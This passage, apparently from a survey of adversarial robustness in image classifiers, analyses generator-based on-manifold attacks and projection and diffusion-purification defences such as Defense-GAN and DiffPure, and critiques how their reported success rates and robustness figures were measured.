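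In their final experiment, Kindermans and Staats drew the curves at 120 by 120 pixels, which quadrupled the number of pixel coordinates without adding latent coordinates. Accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the best latent attack reduced it only to 98.62%. Pixel attacks on the ordinary network became more effective. With noise training, accuracy under pixel attack was 96.50% at a budget of 0.15 but 88.52% at 0.30, the budget that allows the same average change per pixel as at the lower resolution. The sharper images therefore made the classifier more accurate on the manifold but slightly less robust to pixel changes of the same average size. Kindermans and Staats don't expect noise training to keep working indefinitely as images get larger, and they expect a cleaner and larger version of ImageNet to have adversarial examples too.

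## Searches for misclassified images through a generator

A program could recompute the true label of every attacked image in the Squiggles data, but no program can do this for photographs or handwritten digits. For those images, researchers rely on a generator to keep the images plausible and, in the best studies, on people to confirm the class. Some researchers start from a real image, find a latent vector that reproduces it, and move that vector until the classifier's label changes. Others generate an image from scratch for a chosen class and adjust its latent vector until the classifier's label differs from that class. Both methods have found convincing errors, but the published success rates are easy to misread.

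### Starting from a real image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN together with an inverter I, a network that maps an image to a latent vector. They trained the inverter so that g(I(x)) resembles x and I(g(z)) is close to z. For an image x, a natural adversarial example is then g(z*), where z* is the latent vector closest to I(x) with

f(g(z*)) ≠ f(x)

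The search samples latent vectors at random around I(x), widens the range until at least one changes the label, and keeps the closest one that does. It needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients, so it also works on a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees. Because the range widens until the search finds an error, the success rate is not meaningful, and the result is a distance instead.

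This distance is an upper estimate of the latent robustness around I(x), and probably a loose one. For MNIST digits, the latent space had 64 dimensions, so a random step rarely points straight at the boundary. If the boundary were flat, a search with the paper's 5,000 samples per range would typically first succeed at about twice the true distance.

The definition also compares the new prediction with f(x) rather than f(g(I(x))). If the inverter reconstructs x badly and the classifier gives the reconstruction a different label, the search succeeds without changing the latent code. This success is due to a bad reconstruction and doesn't necessarily indicate a weakness in the classifier.

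On 100 test digits, the average latent distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for a LeNet with 98.71%. Distance also rose with accuracy across 80 classifiers, and later did so for most of the networks that Buzhinsky and colleagues scored.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a small human study with 20 digits and 13 responses per question. Participants thought that 88% of the images that fooled the random forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those that fooled LeNet. The search has to go further from the original to fool a more accurate classifier, and the images there look less natural. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask participants which digit each image showed. They assume that small latent steps preserve the class, and acknowledge that some images looked as if they belonged to another class after large steps.

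Their experiment with photographs of churches and towers shows how this can happen. The classifier was only 71.3% accurate, so errors were easy to find. To change the classifier's answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or changed a tree into a tower. If the altered picture contains a new tower, "tower" may well be the right answer.

### Generating an image for a chosen class

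*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image to which the classifier gives a different label than people would. This is the error-region convention, with people as the source of the true label. The definition involves no original image, and therefore no distance from one.

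They used an AC-GAN, as Zhang and colleagues later did, which also trains an auxiliary classifier to recognise an image's class. For a chosen class, the search starts from a random latent vector and balances three aims: the attacked classifier should give a wrong label, the latent vector should stay near its starting point, and the auxiliary classifier should still recognise the chosen class. Without the second aim, every search might end at the same image.

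The auxiliary classifier's agreement can't ensure that an image looks realistic to people, as *AT-GAN* (2019) notes in its account of the method. Song and colleagues therefore showed each image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and took the majority vote. The workers could also answer that the image wasn't legitimate or belonged to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, their majority votes matched the true label 99.6% of the time.

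Two of the attacked classifiers had certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee against small pixel perturbations, and three were adversarially trained against pixel perturbations. The last column gives what Song and colleagues call the success rate.

| Images | Classifier attacked | Accuracy on real images | Share of found images with confirmed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Certified network A | 95.8% | 86.6% |
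| MNIST | Certified network B | 98.2% | 88.8% |
| MNIST | Network of Mądry and colleagues | 98.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN | Adversarially trained ResNet | 96.3% | 84.2% |
| CelebA | Adversarially trained ResNet | 97.3% | 91.1% |

For certified network B, the guarantee implies that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel can cause errors on at most 5.8% of images. Song and colleagues compare this with their 88.8% success rate and rightly add that they haven't broken the defence, because their images are not small perturbations of existing images.

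The two percentages also have different denominators. The 5.8% is a share of all images in a dataset, whereas the 88.8% is a share of only those images that had already fooled the classifier, and counts the ones whose intended class people confirmed. A network that misclassifies one image in a million could have the same 88.8%, as long as the search could find its errors. The comparison with PGD has the same problem. PGD fooled the network of Mądry and colleagues on 10.4% of test digits, which is a kind of error frequency, whereas the 85.2% measures how reliable the labels are in a collection of errors.

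### From single errors to frequency and distance

A single confirmed image proves that a classifier makes errors on plausible images, and Song and colleagues produced thousands. They found these errors in adversarially trained and certified networks, outside the small region around each training image that the networks' defences cover.

A search for errors doesn't measure how common they are, because it doesn't count the correctly classified images it passes along the way. On the two spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, for example, errors were extremely rare, but almost every point was close to one. To estimate how common errors are, one would draw latent vectors at random and ask people to label the images on which the classifier disagrees with the generator's intended class. This would still only give the error rate on generated images.

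Song and colleagues offer an explanation of why errors are easy to reach. Suppose the classifier's score is roughly linear in the latent vector, with weights w₁ to w_d. Moving every coordinate by ε in the worst direction changes the score by

ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

They write this as about ε · d, which is large when there are many latent coordinates. But more coordinates also make the score vary more between ordinary images. For standard Gaussian latent vectors, the score's standard deviation is √(w₁² + … + w_d²), so the change is at most ε · √d standard deviations. With 100 coordinates and ε = 0.1, the change is at most one standard deviation, although ε · d is 10. Their argument also assumes that the classifier is right at every starting point. This can hold only for almost all of them, since the latent vector where the error occurs is also a possible starting point.

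Neither kind of search gives the smallest distance to a misclassified image. Song and colleagues generate images that have no original to measure from, and their latent penalty only makes large moves of z less likely. Zhao and colleagues minimise a distance in latent space, so their result gives no lower bound on r_in.

### Who decides the true class

When a classifier's prediction differs from the class that the generator was meant to draw, either model could be wrong. If the generator draws the wrong class for one latent vector in a thousand, and the classifier mislabels one image in a thousand, about half of the disagreements come from generator errors. If the classifier improves to one error in ten thousand, generator errors cause about ten disagreements in eleven. A search can shift these proportions either way, depending on which kind of failure is easier to reach. An independent check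 of the label therefore matters more as the classifier improves.

Between 9% and 16% of the found images in the table failed the check by human voting. For images meant to show a 1, people confirmed only 48.3% of those that fooled certified network A and 57.3% of those that fooled network B, so without the check, about half of the supposed errors on this digit would have been false alarms.

A majority vote still hides ambiguity. If three workers see a 4 and two see a 9, the image counts as a 4 just as if all five had agreed. On Zhang and Evans's ambiguity scale, where 1 is a tie, the image scores 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8. A classifier that answers "9" counts as wrong, but the error is excusable. Reporting the distribution of votes would separate such images from blatant mistakes. The problem is deeper for CelebA, where the classes are female and male, because a generated face depicts no real person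 and the vote can only record how the face looks.

As a second check, Song and colleagues tested the confirmed digits that had fooled the network of Mądry and colleagues on networks that the search had not targeted. An ordinary ResNet labelled 92.7% of them correctly, and an adversarially trained one 93.7%. Most of the digits were therefore recognisable, and the attacked network's answers were real mistakes. But the digits were also harder than average, since the ordinary ResNet's error rate was 7.3% on them and 0.7% on normal test digits.

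Song and colleagues tested whether images look genuine, separately from which class they show, by asking people to pick out the synthetic image from a pair in which the other was an ordinary digit. People picked correctly 76.8% of the time with generated images that fooled certified network A, and 92.9% with PGD images whose perturbation budget was large enough to fool the network at a similar rate. The generated digits looked more natural than the heavily perturbed ones, but people still detected them more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

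Song and colleagues also added a small amount of optimised pixel noise to the generated image. The noise raised the confirmed share from 84.2% to 91.6% on SVHN but lowered it from 91.1% to 86.7% on CelebA. It also takes the image out of the generator's range, so only the results without the noise concern errors on images that g can produce.

### Why latent attacks can appear stronger than pixel attacks

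Xiao and colleagues compared pixel attacks with two kinds of on-manifold attack, Gen-AE and Eigen-AE. Gen-AE encodes an image and runs PGD on its latent vector, while Eigen-AE restricts pixel perturbations to high-variance directions. They concluded that on-manifold attacks succeed more often, which seems to contradict the GAN measurements, where r_unc was far smaller than r_in.

For Gen-AE, the conflict comes largely from comparing budgets in different units. The tilted two-pixel classifier described earlier has r_Z = 1, r_in = 2 and r_unc = 0.20. A latent attack with a budget of 1.1 succeeds, while a pixel attack with a budget of 0.1 fails. The latent attack therefore has the higher success rate, even though it has to move the image ten times as far as an unconstrained pixel attack would. With a pixel budget of 0.3, both attacks would succeed.

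The results also vary more between datasets than the conclusion suggests. On MNIST, the pixel attack was stronger against an ordinary network, reducing its accuracy to 3.92%, compared with 10.74% under the latent attack. On ImageNet, both attacks reduced accuracy to almost zero (0.00% for the pixel attack and 0.26% for the latent one). The latent attack was clearly stronger against ordinary networks only on CIFAR-100, where it reduced accuracy to 0.34%, compared with 7.31% under the pixel attack. It was slightly stronger on CIFAR-10.

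On those two datasets the generator was a conditional VAE that Xiao and colleagues describe as not good enough. On CIFAR-10, even small latent changes blurred the image, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the blur. A simple control would be the classifier's accuracy on reconstructed images before any attack, but they don't report it.

Reconstruction error can easily exceed the pixel budget. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack may change each value by up to 8/255, so the perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most (8/255) · √3,072 ≈ 1.7. The autoencoder in the dimpled-manifold experiments reconstructed CIFAR-10 images at an average distance of 7.9 from the originals. If the VAE of Xiao and colleagues was similar, their latent attack started more than four times as far from the original image as the pixel attack could reach.

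Eigen-AE avoids these problems because it starts from the real image and measures all perturbations by their Euclidean length. Its unrestricted attacks were the strongest, which agrees with r_unc ≤ r_in, and its attacks in high-variance directions were stronger than those in low-variance ones. The GAN measurements compared perturbations within the generator's range only with unrestricted ones, not with perturbations that have to leave the range.

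Two kinds of perturbation can also have similar success rates at one budget when their distances differ greatly. If a CIFAR-10 pixel is typically at half its maximum, the DCGAN measurements for the standard Wide ResNet correspond to a 25th percentile of about 0.16 for r_in and 0.006 for r_unc. Xiao and colleagues used a Euclidean budget of 0.5 for adversarial training in this experiment. If their attacks had the same budget, it was several times larger than both values, so either kind of perturbation could succeed on many images despite the thirtyfold gap between the distances.

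Their theory is consistent with the GAN measurements, but only the experiments give evidence that on-manifold perturbations cause errors. For Gaussian data in a flat subspace, they show that the worst perturbation on the subspace raises the loss by a finite amount, while one that leaves the subspace can raise it without limit. The loss in these theorems measures how improbable an image is for its class, not whether the classifier gets it wrong. The perturbation that raises it most moves the image directly away from its class average, which can also be away from the decision boundary. For example, with class averages at −1 and 1 and a boundary at 0, the worst perturbation of an image at 3 moves it beyond 3.

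### Searches with the Stable Diffusion autoencoder

The generators in these studies were small. The Latent Transfer Attack of Shaar and colleagues uses the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion v1.5, which can encode and rebuild almost any photograph. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, images optimised against a ResNet-50 fooled nine networks, including the ResNet-50 itself, 89.9% of the time on average. The best competing attack reached 83.4%.

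Shaar and colleagues encoded and decoded the photographs without an attack, a control missing from the Gen-AE experiments. The success rate was only 10.2%, so reconstruction error can't explain the result.

The distances are much larger than the stated pixel budget of 16/255 suggests, because the attack only penalises exceeding it. Shaar and colleagues report image quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, from which we can calculate the typical change per pixel value (the root mean square):

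change = 255 · 10^(−ratio/20)

Reconstruction alone gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.98 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 13 steps out of 255. The full attack gives 22.26 decibels, or about 20 steps. The typical change couldn't exceed 16 steps if every value stayed within the limit of 16, so the attack must often have exceeded the limit. Tightening the limit to 4 steps or loosening it to 32 hardly affected the success rate, which stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%. The attack can't stay within a limit of 4 because reconstruction alone typically changes values by about 13.

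The competing attack with an 83.4% success rate changed pixels by about 11 or 12 steps, so the two success rates were measured at different distances. The latent attack's own success rate also rose with distance. Without the smoothing step that suppresses visible artefacts, it was 98.2%, and the typical change was about 26 steps. This doesn't make the attack less useful for fooling unfamiliar classifiers, which was its purpose, but we can't infer from its success rates that errors in the decoder's range are closer than other errors.

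The size of the autoencoder's latent space affects how strongly it restricts the images. The autoencoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and stores four numbers at each position, so a 256 by 256 colour image becomes 32 · 32 · 4 = 4,096 latent coordinates.

| Generator | Latent coordinates | Image coordinates | Image coordinates per latent coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN for digits, Zhao and colleagues | 64 | 784 | 12 |
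| VAE for CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues | 128 | 3,072 | 24 |
| Stable Diffusion autoencoder, Shaar and colleagues | 4,096 | 196,608 | 48 |
| GAN for churches and towers, Zhao and colleagues | 128 | 12,288 | 96 |

The Stable Diffusion autoencoder is more restrictive than the VAE for CIFAR-10 by the ratio in the last column, but it gives an attacker 4,096 directions to choose from instead of 128. Large photographs probably have more degrees of freedom than the 20 or so that Salvatore and colleagues estimated for one CIFAR-10 class, but they are unlikely to have thousands.

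The decoder's range is therefore a poor model of the data manifold. It excludes most fine pixel noise, and the perturbations of Shaar and colleagues are smooth, but it allows smooth changes that no camera would record. The attack leaves out the diffusion model, which normally generates latent vectors that decode into natural pictures, so the search can reach vectors that this model would almost never generate.

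Shaar and colleagues asked eight participants whether each image they saw was original or modified. The participants judged 91.5% of untouched photographs to be original, but only 19.0% of images from the latent attack, about the same as for one of the pixel attacks (19.2%).

Attacks that use the diffusion model itself should keep images closer to the data. A diffusion model allows both kinds of search. One can run a deterministic version of the model backwards to find the latent vector of a real image and then change that vector, or steer each step of the generation with a classifier's gradients. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists eighteen papers on diffusion-based attacks against image classifiers. It compares attacks across images and text on five criteria: success, transfer to other models, number of queries, fluency of text and evasion of defences.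 The criteria do not include distance from an original image or a check of the image's true class.

In the same user study, people judged 57.0% of the images from DiffAttack, one of these diffusion-based methods, to be original, compared with only 11.5% for the strongest pixel attack. DiffAttack's changes were much harder to see even though they were larger, typically about 17 steps per pixel value rather than 11 or 12. However, it fooled classifiers less often, with an average success rate of 51.1%. The participants judged only whether an image looked modified, so an image could pass as original even if the attack had changed its true class.

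## Experiments that project inputs onto a generator before classifying them

Theorem 2 of Fawzi and colleagues guarantees that f̃, which classifies the generated image closest to the input instead of the input itself, has an r_unc of at least r_in/2. Several defences use this method with a trained generator and an approximate search for the closest image, which makes them practical tests of the theorem. They appeared highly robust at first, but most of that robustness disappeared under stronger attacks.

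### The guarantee in numbers

We can calculate the theorem's guarantee for the six classifiers that Fawzi and colleagues measured on GAN images. The theorem holds for every generated image, so it also holds for the 25th percentiles of the two distances. The table gives these percentiles in thousandths of the average image length.

| Images | Classifier | Measured r_unc of f | Guaranteed r_unc of f̃ | Guaranteed / measured |
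|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | LeNet | 3.9 | 16.5 | 4.2 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 11 | 15.5 | 1.4 |
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 0.23 | 2.4 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.20 | 2.95 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 2.0 | 4.15 | 2.1 |

The guaranteed gain is half of r_in/r_unc, so it is large only where r_in is much larger than r_unc. Projection would make LeNet at least four times as robust, but the guaranteed robustness of ResNet-101 is barely above its robustness without projection. If r_in is less than twice r_unc, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

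These figures are optimistic because an imperfect search overestimates r_in. If the true r_in of ResNet-101 is more than about 10% below the measured value, its guarantee falls below the measured r_unc. For the same to happen with LeNet, the true r_in would have to be less than a quarter of the measured value.

A classifier can also remain fragile after a large relative gain in robustness. If a typical CIFAR-10 pixel is at half its maximum, the guaranteed distance for the standard Wide ResNet is about 0.08, while a common Euclidean budget is 0.5. Projection can't raise the distance above r_in, whose 25th percentile for this network is at most about 0.16. Even with a perfect projection, at least a quarter of the generated images would therefore change label under perturbations well within the usual budget.

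### Defense-GAN

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) places the generator g of a GAN trained on clean images in front of an ordinary classifier. For each input x, the defence searches for the latent vector z that minimises ‖g(z) − x‖² and passes g(z) to the classifier. The search takes L gradient steps from each of R random starting points. Samangouei and colleagues expected the GAN to reproduce clean images almost exactly but not the adversarial changes. The method works with any classifier and does not assume a particular type of attack.

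With L = 200 and R = 10, four classifiers kept 91.6% to 98.9% accuracy on MNIST under the Carlini and Wagner attack, compared with 3% to 14% without the defence. On CelebA faces, with only two starting points, accuracy under the same attack was 75% to 82%, compared with 4% to 7% without the defence.

Their results for a simple attack, which moves every pixel by 0.3 in a single gradient step, should have raised doubts. One classifier kept 98.8% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker knew everything about the classifier and the defence, but only 93.1% or 91.4% when the attacker had no access to either and computed the perturbations on a substitute network. A fully informed attacker could use a substitute too, so 98.8% can't be the accuracy under the strongest attack.

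Samangouei and colleagues considered it an advantage that an attacker has to compute gradients through every step of the search. This is difficult with 200 steps, but adversarial perturbations may still exist nearby.

### Stronger attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that deprive an attack of useful gradients without removing the errors. They found this problem in seven of the nine defences they examined from those accepted at a 2018 conference. They broke six completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

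One of the six was PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to look for the most probable image within a small distance of the input. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% against perturbations of up to 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by using a simple approximation to the gradient of the projection step. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

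The first experiment on Defense-GAN tested how a perfect projection would perform, using a GAN and a classifier with 99.3% accuracy, both trained on MNIST. It searched the GAN's range for images that were close to a test digit but had a different predicted label. A perfect projection returns such an image unchanged, so the classifier still mislabels it. The search always succeeded, at an average distance of about 2.1, which is 1.46 times the 1.45 needed to fool the unprotected classifier.

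This doesn't contradict Theorem 2. If r_in is about 2.1, the theorem guarantees a robustness of only about 1.05, which is less than the unprotected classifier had. Real digits also lie slightly outside the GAN's range, which lowers the guarantee further. Projection could have increased this classifier's robustness by a factor of at most 1.46 on average, because its errors within the range were almost as close as its other errors.

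### Inexact projection

The real Defense-GAN resisted these images better than a perfect projection would have. Its search returned slightly different images, which the classifier often labelled correctly. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the complete defence with approximate gradients, which reduced accuracy to 55% for perturbations of length up to about 4.0.

In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017, revised 2019), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% with the same settings and budget. They looked for generated images that the classifier would mislabel even after small random changes, so slight inaccuracies in the projection no longer mattered. With the original settings of Samangouei and colleagues, accuracy was 5%. The inexact search had made the classifier's errors harder to find but hadn't removed them. However, the budget of 4.0 is almost three times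 the average distance that fooled the unprotected classifier, so these results don't show how Defense-GAN performs against much smaller perturbations.

Samangouei and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the search. The table gives their results for one classifier design, with the search run from ten starting points. The clothing images come from Fashion-MNIST. "Rebuilt" classifiers were trained on the GAN's reconstructions, and "original" classifiers on the images themselves. The attack used a substitute network and could change each pixel by up to 0.3.

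| Gradient steps | Digits, clean, rebuilt | Digits, clean, original | Digits, attacked, rebuilt | Clothing, clean, rebuilt | Clothing, clean, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 91.4% | 79.6% | 80.4% | 76.0% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 95.6% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 81.9% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 98.1% | 93.3% | 94.9% | 85.6% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 90.8% | 96.4% | 91.3% |

More search steps always improved accuracy on clean images. On attacked digits, accuracy rose until about 400 steps and then fell by 2.5 percentage points, because closer reconstructions also kept some of the adversarial noise. Some of the defence's success therefore came from stopping the search before it reached the closest image. The number of starting points mattered even more. With 100 steps, accuracy on clean digits was 70% from one starting point and 99.7% from twenty, so a single search often ended in a poor local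 minimum.

### Images the generator cannot reproduce

Even a perfect search can't closely reconstruct an image that has no close match in the generator's range. The table suggests that this happened with clothing. Samangouei and colleagues argued that training on originals or on reconstructions should make little difference, because the two should look almost the same. This was true for digits after 1,600 steps. For clothing, the classifier trained on originals was still 5 points less accurate on clean images than the one trained on reconstructions, so the reconstructions must have differed noticeably from the originals. A longer search might have closed part of this gap, but some of it probably came from details the GAN couldn't generate.

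Jalal and colleagues analysed a version of projection called Invert and Classify, which searches for a generated image p close to the input. It rejects the input if p is at least η away and otherwise returns the classifier's output, f(p). They didn't recommend this as a defence, and their attack reduced its accuracy to 0%, but it leads to a useful bound.

Take two accepted inputs x and x′ at most ε apart, and let p and p′ be the images the search returns for them. By the triangle inequality,

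‖p − p′‖ ≤ ‖p − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − p′‖ ≤ 2η + ε

If f gives the same label to all generated images within 2η + ε of p, no accepted perturbation of length ε can change the label of x. Unlike Theorem 2, this guarantee doesn't require the search to find the closest image, and a bad search only causes more rejections.

The threshold η must be large enough to accept real images, which makes the bound very weak for photographs. In an experiment on CelebA faces with 12,288 colour values each, Jalal and colleagues set 2η + ε to about 1.57. η was therefore at most 0.78, which allows a typical error of less than two steps out of 255 per colour value. In experiments by Shaar and colleagues, the Stable Diffusion autoencoder typically changed values by about 13 steps when it rebuilt a photograph. Even with that autoencoder, the procedure would reject nearly every real photograph at such a small η.

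### Errors within the range

Improving the search or the generator doesn't remove the classifier's errors on generated images. A perfect generator would reproduce every natural image that the classifier mislabels. Samangouei and colleagues proposed detecting attacks by their reconstruction error, which measures distance from the generator's range, but this can't detect mislabeled images inside the range because their distance is zero.

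Jalal and colleagues searched for pairs of latent vectors that generate nearly identical faces but lead the classifier to predict different genders. Of the pairs that met their distance limit, 57% received different labels. None of these images fooled the complete defence, which Jalal and colleagues attribute to its inexact projection. Testing only the complete defence would therefore have missed the classifier's errors.

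The Robust Manifold Defense addresses this by training the classifier on such pairs. For faces, this training reduced the share of pairs with different labels to 22%. On MNIST, the researchers alternated it with ordinary adversarial training and tested the classifier with PGD on real test digits. Accuracy was 96.26% at a Euclidean budget of 1.5, compared with 89.93% for the method of Mądry and colleagues and 91.88% for TRADES.

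At a budget of 2.5, well above the training budget, the new classifier still had 95.21% accuracy, compared with 76.09% and 69.59% for the other two. Its loss of only one point is surprisingly small. This could reflect real robustness, but PGD may also have missed successful perturbations, as gradient attacks on Defense-GAN did. PGD results alone are not enough to tell which.

### Purification with diffusion models

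Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the search for the closest image with a diffusion model. Their method, DiffPure, first adds random noise to the input x:

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

Here n is standard Gaussian noise, and α is between 0 and 1. A smaller α means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise should hide the adversarial perturbation while leaving enough of the image to recover its class.

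DiffPure isn't a projection, and Theorem 2 doesn't apply to it, although both methods move an input towards plausible images. DiffPure changes clean images as well, and its result may be further from the input than the original image was. It is also random, so the same input can receive different labels on different runs. Defining its robustness therefore requires a rule for choosing one label, such as taking the most frequent.

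Nie and colleagues give two theoretical results. The first is that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images. The second is a bound on how far the purified image can be from the clean one:

distance ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(1/α − 1) · C + ½ · log(1/α) · S

Here δ is the adversarial perturbation, C is at least √(2m) for m pixel values, and S depends on how strongly the diffusion model corrects the image. The last two terms grow with the noise, which explains why too much noise destroys the image.

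But the bound is smallest at α = 1, where there is no noise and DiffPure does nothing, so the bound can't show that purification brings an image closer to the original. It is also loose. For a CIFAR-10 image and α = 0.99, the second term alone is at least 7.9, while a perturbation within the usual budget of 8/255 has a length of at most 3.5 if pixel values range from −1 to 1.

The noise does provide a guarantee for individual images, though a weak one. Two inputs at distance δ become two overlapping Gaussian distributions. Whatever happens to the noisy images afterwards, the probability of any label can differ between the two inputs by at most

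2Φ( δ · √α / (2√(1 − α)) ) − 1

To keep this difference below 38% for a perturbation of length 3.5, α would have to be below 0.08, and the image would be mostly noise. With less noise, any robustness must come from how the diffusion model and the classifier handle the noisy image. Such robustness is hard to prove and has to be tested.

### Later evaluations of purification

In the first tests, which used AutoAttack with maximum-norm budgets, Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy up to 5.44 percentage points above that of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 points above on ImageNet. For types of attack that the adversarially trained networks hadn't seen in training, the advantage was as large as 36 points. Aware of the problems with earlier defences, they computed gradients through the entire purification process. Storing every step would have taken too much memory,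 so they recovered the gradient by solving a second equation, and its accuracy depends on how accurately that equation is solved numerically.

Later work found these tests too weak. *DiffAttack* (2023), which is unrelated to the image-editing attack of the same name that Shaar and colleagues tested, identified three obstacles for earlier attacks: gradients vanish or explode over the many denoising steps, computing them takes too much memory, and randomness changes the target from run to run. Its attack, designed to overcome these obstacles, succeeded against purification defences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, also questioned the reliability of the original evaluations. They trained a diffusion model specifically to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones, because a standard model has to trade off removing adversarial noise against recovering the image.

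As of 2026, purification isn't the leading defence. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes it as computationally demanding to run and vulnerable to attacks that account for its randomness. RobustBench doesn't list defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop at test time, because stronger attacks often break them and testing them reliably takes a lot of computation. This rule would exclude both DiffPure and Defense-GAN. Their absence from the ranking therefore isn't evidence about their robustness, but it means they can't be compared with the listed networks under the same standard test.

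### Choosing the class that explains the input best

After projection, f still classifies the image, so its errors on generated images remain. One can instead train a generator for each class and choose the class whose generator comes closest to reproducing the input, which removes the need for f. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) proposes this method and argues that it is robust by construction and does not rely on obfuscated gradients.

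A short calculation gives the conditions for this. Let dᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the closest image that the generator for class i can produce. Moving x by ε changes each of these distances by at most ε, so the prediction remains i as long as

ε < ½ · ( smallest dⱼ(x) over the other classes − dᵢ(x) )

In the two-pixel example, suppose the generator for "+" produces the points (2z, 0) with z above 0, and the generator for "−" produces those with z below 0. The point (2, 0) is at distance 0 from the first set and 2 from the second, so the label is safe up to a distance of 1. The actual robustness is 2, because changing the second pixel doesn't affect which set is closer, whereas the tilted classifier gives that pixel a weight of 10.

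If a photograph is 8.0 from the closest image of its own class and 8.2 from the closest image of another class, the guarantee is only 0.1. If the generator for the digit 4 can also produce a 9, a clear 9 may be at distance zero from both classes. Misclassifications of images within the range of g therefore result from errors in the generators. As with Defense-GAN, the search for the closest image also has to succeed, but here it must do so for every class.

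Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, used probabilities instead of distances. Their "deep Bayes" classifiers learn how likely an image x is for each class y and apply Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

Deep Bayes classifiers model p(x | y) with a VAE-like network that averages over latent vectors. If this network assumes Gaussian pixel noise with a small variance σ², the generated image closest to x dominates the average, and the score of class i is roughly −dᵢ(x)²/(2σ²), where dᵢ(x) is the distance from x to the closest image generated for class i. Deep Bayes then makes nearly the same decision as choosing the class with the smallest dᵢ(x). With a larger σ², the score also depends on how many latent vectors produce images similar to x.

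Li, Bradshaw and Sharma wanted to test the conjecture that adversarial examples lie far from the data manifold. If it is true, a classifier that models the data should resist them, and its model can also be used to reject inputs with a low probability. They point out that a separate generator, such as the one in Defense-GAN, can't detect an attack that stays on the manifold and exploits only the classifier. A deep Bayes classifier uses the same model to classify inputs and detect attacks.

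Their classifiers were more robust than ordinary networks on MNIST and on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with aeroplanes and frogs. In the main detection tests, however, the attacker didn't know about the detector. A bigger problem was that their fully generative classifiers labelled fewer than 50% of clean images correctly on the full ten-class CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so they couldn't have matched the adversarially trained network that later reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. A hybrid that combined the generative classifier with features from an ordinary network was more robust on the ten-class task than the ordinary network alone, but it no longer modelled the image itself.

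### Diffusion classifiers

The same idea is more practical with diffusion models, which model images much better than the VAEs of 2019. Huang and colleagues explain that a diffusion classifier adds noise to the input, removes it once for each class with the model conditioned on that class, and chooses the class whose result is most similar to the input. They cite work that found these classifiers robust to adversarial perturbations and to misleading correlations in the training data, with errors more like people's. Diffusion classifiers can also provide certified robustness when combined with randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input.

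The computation a diffusion classifier needs grows with the number of classes. It takes ten denoising runs per noise sample for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet, and an attacker who computes gradients has to backpropagate through all of them. Huang and colleagues note that this limits full evaluation on ImageNet. High accuracy on a small sample of images, or under an attack with few steps, is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than the same accuracy for an ordinary network.

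A less compute-intensive approach uses only the diffusion model's internal features. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, added noise to each image, passed it through a frozen diffusion model, and trained a small classifier on the activations. This is not a generative classifier in the sense above, because it doesn't compare how well different classes explain the image. On CIFAR-10, their most robust classifier had 56% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73% on clean images. They acknowledge that adversarially trained networks do better on both measures.

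The 56% is probably too high even for this classifier. Its accuracy was 44% under APGD, an improved version of PGD included in AutoAttack, and 37% under an older iterative attack. If all the attacks had the same budget, an attacker could choose the strongest, and robust accuracy would be at most 37%. Random noise in the classifier may explain why AutoAttack, though supposedly stronger, did worse. Huang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with an attack that averages over this noise and report that robust accuracy dropped substantially.

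They also fixed the noise, so that the classifier always gave the same answer for a given input, and trained a linear classifier on frozen diffusion features. It resisted small perturbations better than a standard network but still needed adversarial training to be competitive. According to Huang and colleagues, the most effective use of diffusion models for robustness so far has been generating extra images for adversarial training. The resulting classifier runs without a generator, so one can test it with ordinary attacks.

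## Experiments that train classifiers on latent and pixel perturbations

Adversarial training usually perturbs the pixels of each training image. With a generator, researchers can instead perturb the latent vector, or perturb both, and the trained classifier still runs without the generator. They can measure how much robustness to one kind of perturbation carries over to the other by training the same network on clean images, on pixel perturbations, on latent perturbations and on both, then testing each version against both kinds of attack.

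### The two attacks

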